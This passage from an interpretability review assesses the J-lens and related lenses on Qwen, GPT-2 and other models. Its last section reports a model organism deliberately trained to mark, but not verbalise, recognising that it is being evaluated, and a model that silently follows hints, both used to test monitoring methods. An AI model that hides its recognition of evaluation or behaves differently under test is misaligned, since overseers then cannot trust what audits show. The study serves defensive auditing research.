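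He finds Anthropic's arithmetic experiments more convincing. In these, the intermediate results of a calculation affect the answer in successive bands of layers, in the order the calculation uses them. Vectors made from average activations, without the J-lens, give the same bands.

He is more doubtful about the blackmail scenario, where removing the vectors for "fake" and similar words made the model mention a test less often. Banning those words from the output might have had the same effect, and whether a model writes that it is in a test affects what it writes next. The intervention could therefore have changed the model's behavior by changing its wording, without changing what it had recognized.

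Nanda expects the lens to miss concepts that have no single token and to show some words the model isn't using. He recommends it for suggesting explanations of a model's behavior but considers it less useful for confirming them. He also expects errors in the vectors to matter more for interventions than for readouts, because removing a slightly wrong direction leaves part of the concept behind.

### Tokens that ask what a sentence means

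Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for Chinese phrases that take several tokens in English, so the lens can identify some more complicated concepts. Nanda, Blank and Bhatia noticed four such tokens, with meanings such as "what does it mean" and "this sentence". The lens showed them on puns, crossword clues and lines of verse, where it isn't obvious how to read the text. After a line about a drummer boy marching, they came just before "song" and "poem". They mostly disappeared when the prompt began with "A poem:".

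In a follow-up forum post, the group pushed activations away from these tokens' vectors. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", the unaltered model explained the pun, while the altered one listed the health benefits of eggs. The push consistently made the model worse at recognizing puns, rhymes and hints at wordplay. Pushing along random vectors had little or no effect, so general damage to the model is a less likely explanation.

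However, simply removing the vectors usually changed nothing. The group gave the same explanation Nanda had, that a J-lens vector only approximates the direction the model uses.

In another example, the group asked for the least common multiple of two numbers, and the lens showed "gcd", for greatest common divisor. Multiplying the numbers and dividing by this divisor gives their least common multiple. But the J-lens vector for "gcd" had no causal effect, so the group built a vector for each divisor by averaging activations on problems with that divisor. For 27 and 90, the divisor is 9 and the answer is 270. Replacing the vector for 9 with the one for 3 changed the answer to 810, which is 27 × 90 / 3.

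So the word in the readout correctly named something the model was computing, even though its J-lens vector had no effect. An unsuccessful swap along J-lens vectors is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use a concept. The group also ran an automated search for more tokens of this kind, but only a few non-obvious candidates passed its filters.

### A failed replication on GPT-2

A self-described beginner reported in a forum post that the J-lens does worse than the logit lens on GPT-2 Small at all 11 layers tested. The code passed two sensible checks. Using the identity matrix as J reproduced the logit lens exactly, and the computed gradients matched the effects of small changes to within one part in a million.

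The main test measured how highly each lens ranked the token the model predicted next, on 60 prompts. The logit lens gave that token a median rank between 1 and 43 at every layer. The J-lens's median rank was in the thousands in early layers and between about 5 and 38 in the last two. Fitting the J-lens on 150 texts instead of 30 made little difference.

This test rewards next-token prediction. Gurnee and colleagues also found that the J-lens was the worst at this through most of the network. The GPT-2 result gives little evidence about whether the lens recovers intermediate concepts, which is what they designed it to do.

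A second test is harder to dismiss because it measured the probability each lens assigned to the tokens one to five places ahead, where the J-lens should benefit from including effects on later positions. The J-lens still did worse at every distance, by 8 to 9 nats, so it assigned the correct token a probability thousands of times lower. But the words that an activation generally makes more likely may not appear among the next five tokens of a particular text.

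Token frequency also distorts the rankings. Both lenses add a fixed score to each token, whatever the activation, and these scores correlated at about 0.66 with the logarithm of token frequency. Subtracting them worsened the logit lens's median rank at the first layer from 43 to 910, so much of its apparent success there came from favoring common tokens. The J-lens's median rank also worsened, from 2,759 to 40,992, and it still did worse than the logit lens at every layer.

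The author also tried keeping only the largest 1% of the entries in J. The lens then won at seven of the 11 layers, but it gave only nine different top tokens across the 60 prompts, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. Evidently, a lens can score well on this test even when its top tokens have little to do with the text.

Part of the problem may be how GPT-2 treats the start of a text. Leaving the first 32 tokens out of the average improved the J-lens's typical rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408, but it still did much worse than the logit lens. On Claude, leaving out the first few tokens made no noticeable difference.

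Model size might matter, but these experiments can't show whether it does. The author reports that the gap widened on GPT-2 Medium, which is nearly three times as large as the small model, but for later tokens the J-lens was behind by 5.0 to 7.3 nats, less than on the small model. The gap between nearer and more distant tokens did widen. GPT-2 is also an old model on which the logit lens works unusually well, so a comparison with Qwen mixes size with many other differences. A fairer test would use intermediate concepts that GPT-2 can handle, such as the correct spelling of a mistyped word.

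### Average slopes and fitted slopes

Nanda argues that a Jacobian is a better basis for a lens than a regression, which fits a straight-line rule to many pairs of activations and outputs. Suppose a layer of the model represents basketball. A regression would predict what the final layer will represent, including associations that later layers have yet to compute. The Jacobian only measures what a tiny increase in "basketball" makes the model more likely to output, and a tiny increase isn't enough to trigger much of that later processing.

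*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, a preprint that Yan and colleagues posted in August 2026, seems to contradict this. It uses a theorem of Charles Stein, which implies that if the activations follow a normal distribution, the average Jacobian equals the matrix that a least-squares regression would find.

The function f(x) = x³ is a one-dimensional example. Let x have a standard normal distribution, with average 0 and variance 1. The gradient is 3x², and x² averages 1, so the average gradient is 3. The least-squares slope is the average of x × f(x), or x⁴, divided by the average of x². The average of x⁴ is 3, so the slope is also 3.

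The reason is that the normal density p(x) has slope −x × p(x). Integration by parts moves the derivative from f to p, which gives

average of f′(x) = average of x × f(x)

and with a variance of 1, the right side is the least-squares slope.

The equality can fail in at least two ways, which the last three rows of this table illustrate.

| Output | Distribution of x | Average gradient | Least-squares slope |
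|---|---|---|---|
| x³ | Standard normal | 3 | 3 |
| x³ | Uniform from −1 to 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| A smooth switch, flat near 0 and near 1 | 0 or 1, equally often | 0 | 1 |
| x + z, where z has a correlation of 0.8 with x | Standard normal, as is z | 1 | 1.8 |

In the second and third rows, x isn't normally distributed. The switch is close to what Nanda describes. If a concept is either absent or fully present, and later layers compute an association only when it is present, then a regression finds the association but the gradient is zero at both points. Real activations probably fall somewhere between a normal distribution and the switch. Liu and Han found lopsided and spiky components in GPT-2, so its activations are not normal in every direction.

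In the last row, x is normal, but the output also depends on a second variable, z. The gradient holds z fixed, while the regression coefficient on x includes some of z's effect because z is correlated with x. The same problem arises in a transformer, where the final activation also depends on activations at other positions that are correlated with the one being read. The theorem assumes the output is a function of a single activation, so it wouldn't guarantee that the gradient and regression agree in a real model even if every activation were normal.

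The theorem is consistent with the large differences that Gurnee and colleagues found between the J-lens and the tuned lens, a fitted map. Both of the reasons above apply, and the tuned lens also has a different target. It is trained to match the model's next-token probabilities, while the regression in the theorem predicts the average of the present and later final activations. Researchers could test how much the Jacobian itself contributes by fitting a regression to that same average and comparing the concepts it recovers with those the J-lens recovers.

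### Why early layers are noisy

Yan and colleagues use the theorem to explain why J-lens readouts are noisy in early layers. They separate two errors:

- **Curvature.** No straight line can follow a curve exactly. For x³ with a standard normal x, the best line leaves 40% of the variance unexplained.
- **Non-normal activations.** The average Jacobian then differs from the best linear map, as in the second row of the table.

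In Qwen3-8B, both errors shrink as the layer being read gets closer to the output. This is consistent with the noise in early layers, but also with almost any account in which errors build up over many layers.

The preprint also examines which pairs of positions dominate the average. It defines the energy of a pair as the squared size of the Jacobian between its two positions. A small share of the pairs has most of the energy. Many of these pairs link a position with itself. Others involve a few positions that influence many later ones or are influenced by many earlier ones.

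Yan and colleagues refitted the lens using only the highest-energy pairs. They scored each version by counting the combinations of layer and token position where an intermediate concept ranked in the top ten.

| Pairs kept | Average count over six tasks | Two-step facts only |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18.7 | 16.6 |
| Top 50% | 18.6 | 15.6 |
| Top 20% | 22.1 | 16.4 |
| Top 10% | 22.0 | 15.8 |
| Top 1% | 16.5 | 13.3 |
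| Same position only | 17.1 | 13.3 |
| All except same position | 15.0 | 16.8 |

Keeping the top 20% of pairs raised the average count by 18%. It helped on five of the tasks, including typos and questions that mix languages, but not on two-step facts, the clearest test of intermediate reasoning. The preprint includes no comparison with a random 20% of pairs and describes the work as in progress.

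The last two rows are relevant to why the J-lens improves on the logit lens. Nanda attributes most of its advantage to effects on later tokens. For instance, when a model reads "Michael Jordan", it may look up "basketball" long before it would output the word. The results on two-step facts support his explanation, since the lens did no worse without the same-position pairs but did worse when it used only those pairs. On average, though, the same-position pairs alone kept about nine tenths of the full lens's count, so how well his explanation holds seems to depend on the task.

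Other researchers have questioned using the same average Jacobian for every activation. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, also a preprint, describes a "J++-lens" that sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobians within each cluster, and combines the eight matrices with separate weights.

### The R-lens

The R-lens is a competing method that computes the Jacobians differently. In the forum post *R-Lens: Making J-Lens More Faithful on Early Layers*, Blank and colleagues (2026) fit the lens with the backward pass of relevance patching, which also halves the gradients where two factors multiply. They leave the attention weights unfrozen, and the rest of the method is the same as for the J-lens.

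They compared the two on models with between 4 billion and 284 billion parameters and measured how often an intermediate concept ranked in the top ten at each layer. The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest dense model or the smallest mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. It did better on all the others, and its lead grew with model size.

In their examples, the R-lens showed "Japan" on the word "sushi" at layer 2, while the J-lens first showed it at layer 14. On "Jordan", the R-lens showed "basketball" at layer 4, compared with layer 20 for the J-lens. On "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first at around layer 5, where the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th.

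The size of the R-lens's lead over the J-lens may partly reflect tuning. According to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, the page that distributes the fitted lenses, the R-lenses for two of the mixture-of-experts models use whichever settings gave the best readouts in trials. The J-lens has no matching settings to tune. One of those two models is the largest, which also showed the biggest lead.

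Anthropic's measurements left open whether the early layers contain nothing to read or the J-lens fails to read what is there. The R-lens helps answer this, and Blank and colleagues conclude that the content is there. Their best evidence comes from 30 two-step questions, where they removed each lens's direction for the intermediate concept and measured how much accuracy fell. In all but two of the models, removing the R-lens direction from the first half of the layers reduced accuracy more than removing the other lenses' directions.

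But "Japan" could appear at layer 2 either because the model already represents Japan there or because the activation represents only "sushi", which later layers will connect with Japan. A matrix that summarises those later layers could make the connection itself. Blank and colleagues also trained probes to estimate the earliest layer at which concepts are readable. For landmarks, the concept appeared in the R-lens output before the probe could identify it reliably. This isn't decisive, because they call the probes a crude guide. But the same result would also be expected if the lens sometimes showed concepts before the model had computed them, which is the fault that Gurnee and colleagues found in the tuned lens.

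As with relevance patching, success here is weaker support for gradients as such, since part of it comes from changing the gradient.

### Concepts longer than one token

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, a preprint, extends both lenses to phrases such as "black hole". Its method, Concept Lens, has two stages:

1. Take likely opening tokens from the lens, such as "black". Give each one to the model together with the original prompt, and have the model complete the phrase.
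2. Put each completed phrase into a fixed text that asks the model to remember it. Compare the resulting activations with the one being read, and rank the phrases together with ordinary tokens.

The second stage doesn't use the probability of the phrase, so it doesn't favor a guess for being fluent. To check this stage, the researchers split words such as "airport" into "air" and "port" and used the pieces to try to identify the whole word's vector among 500 candidates. The match was correct at least 98% of the time, compared with at most 67% for simpler ways of using the pieces.

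The main test used 2,400 fill-in-the-blank prompts whose intermediate concept takes several tokens, on five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. A prompt counted as a success if the right phrase ranked in the top ten at any layer in the model's middle range, which is a generous criterion. Concept Lens succeeded on 36.6% of prompts when built on the J-lens and 54.5% when built on the R-lens. The template lens, which Gurnee and colleagues proposed for longer words, succeeded on 21.7%.

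Most failures came from the first stage. When the researchers added the right phrase to the candidates by hand, it reached the top ten for 80% to 99% of prompts, depending on the model and the lens. The first stage also receives the prompt, and a capable model can often infer "black hole" from a description without the activation. The models completed the phrase correctly 89.9% of the time when given the prompt and the correct first token. Evidence that the activation contains the concept therefore has to come from the ranking stage. A useful control would be to add plausible but wrong phrases by hand and check how often they also reach the top ten.

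### How often the readouts are right

All the tests so far use prompts chosen because they require a known concept. An auditor needs to know how often the lens is right when the concept may or may not be present.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, a preprint, provides labels for one such case. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol "§" in its answer when it recognizes that it is being evaluated, and to avoid mentioning this in its reasoning. They tried to predict the symbol from earlier activations, using a J-lens fitted to the original model. They scored lists of words about evaluation and deployment in 22 different ways. The table gives each score's AUROC (0.5 is chance) just before the model starts to reason.

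| Test prompts | Anthropic's word list | Best of the 22 J-lens scores |
|---|---|---|
| User chats | 0.676 | 0.821 |
| Reasoning problems | 0.542 | 0.777 |
| Prompts built to test evaluation awareness | 0.519 | 0.657 |
| Prompts with evaluation cues | 0.446 | 0.516 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 |

Anthropic's word list did little better than guessing. The best J-lens score did better than the best of ten probes, at 0.661, but choosing the best of 22 scores after seeing the results inflates the J-lens score. The figure for reasoning problems is also hard to interpret, because the first word of those prompts predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. The researchers conclude that none of the methods they tested is reliable.

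This may be an unusually hard case for the J-lens. The lens measures how ready a model is to say a word, and the researchers had trained this model not to talk about evaluation. But auditors may well face the same difficulty, since they are most interested in what a model recognizes but doesn't say.

A forum commenter reports a smaller test on a model that silently follows hints. A detector built on a J-lens for Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.746 on new examples, compared with 0.690 for a baseline that only counts words. The lead was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance. On control inputs without the hidden behavior, the lens scored 0.591, with an interval from 0.532 to 0.659. The commenter calls this chance level, but if guessing would score 0.5, the whole interval is above chance.

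*U-Space*, a preprint with a more favorable result, uses J-lens vectors for words of doubt and certainty to predict whether a model's answer is wrong. It reports better predictions than established methods for three models on four benchmarks. Its score multiplies the J-lens measurement by the average entropy of the model's predictions, a standard measure of uncertainty, so the result can't be attributed to the J-lens alone.
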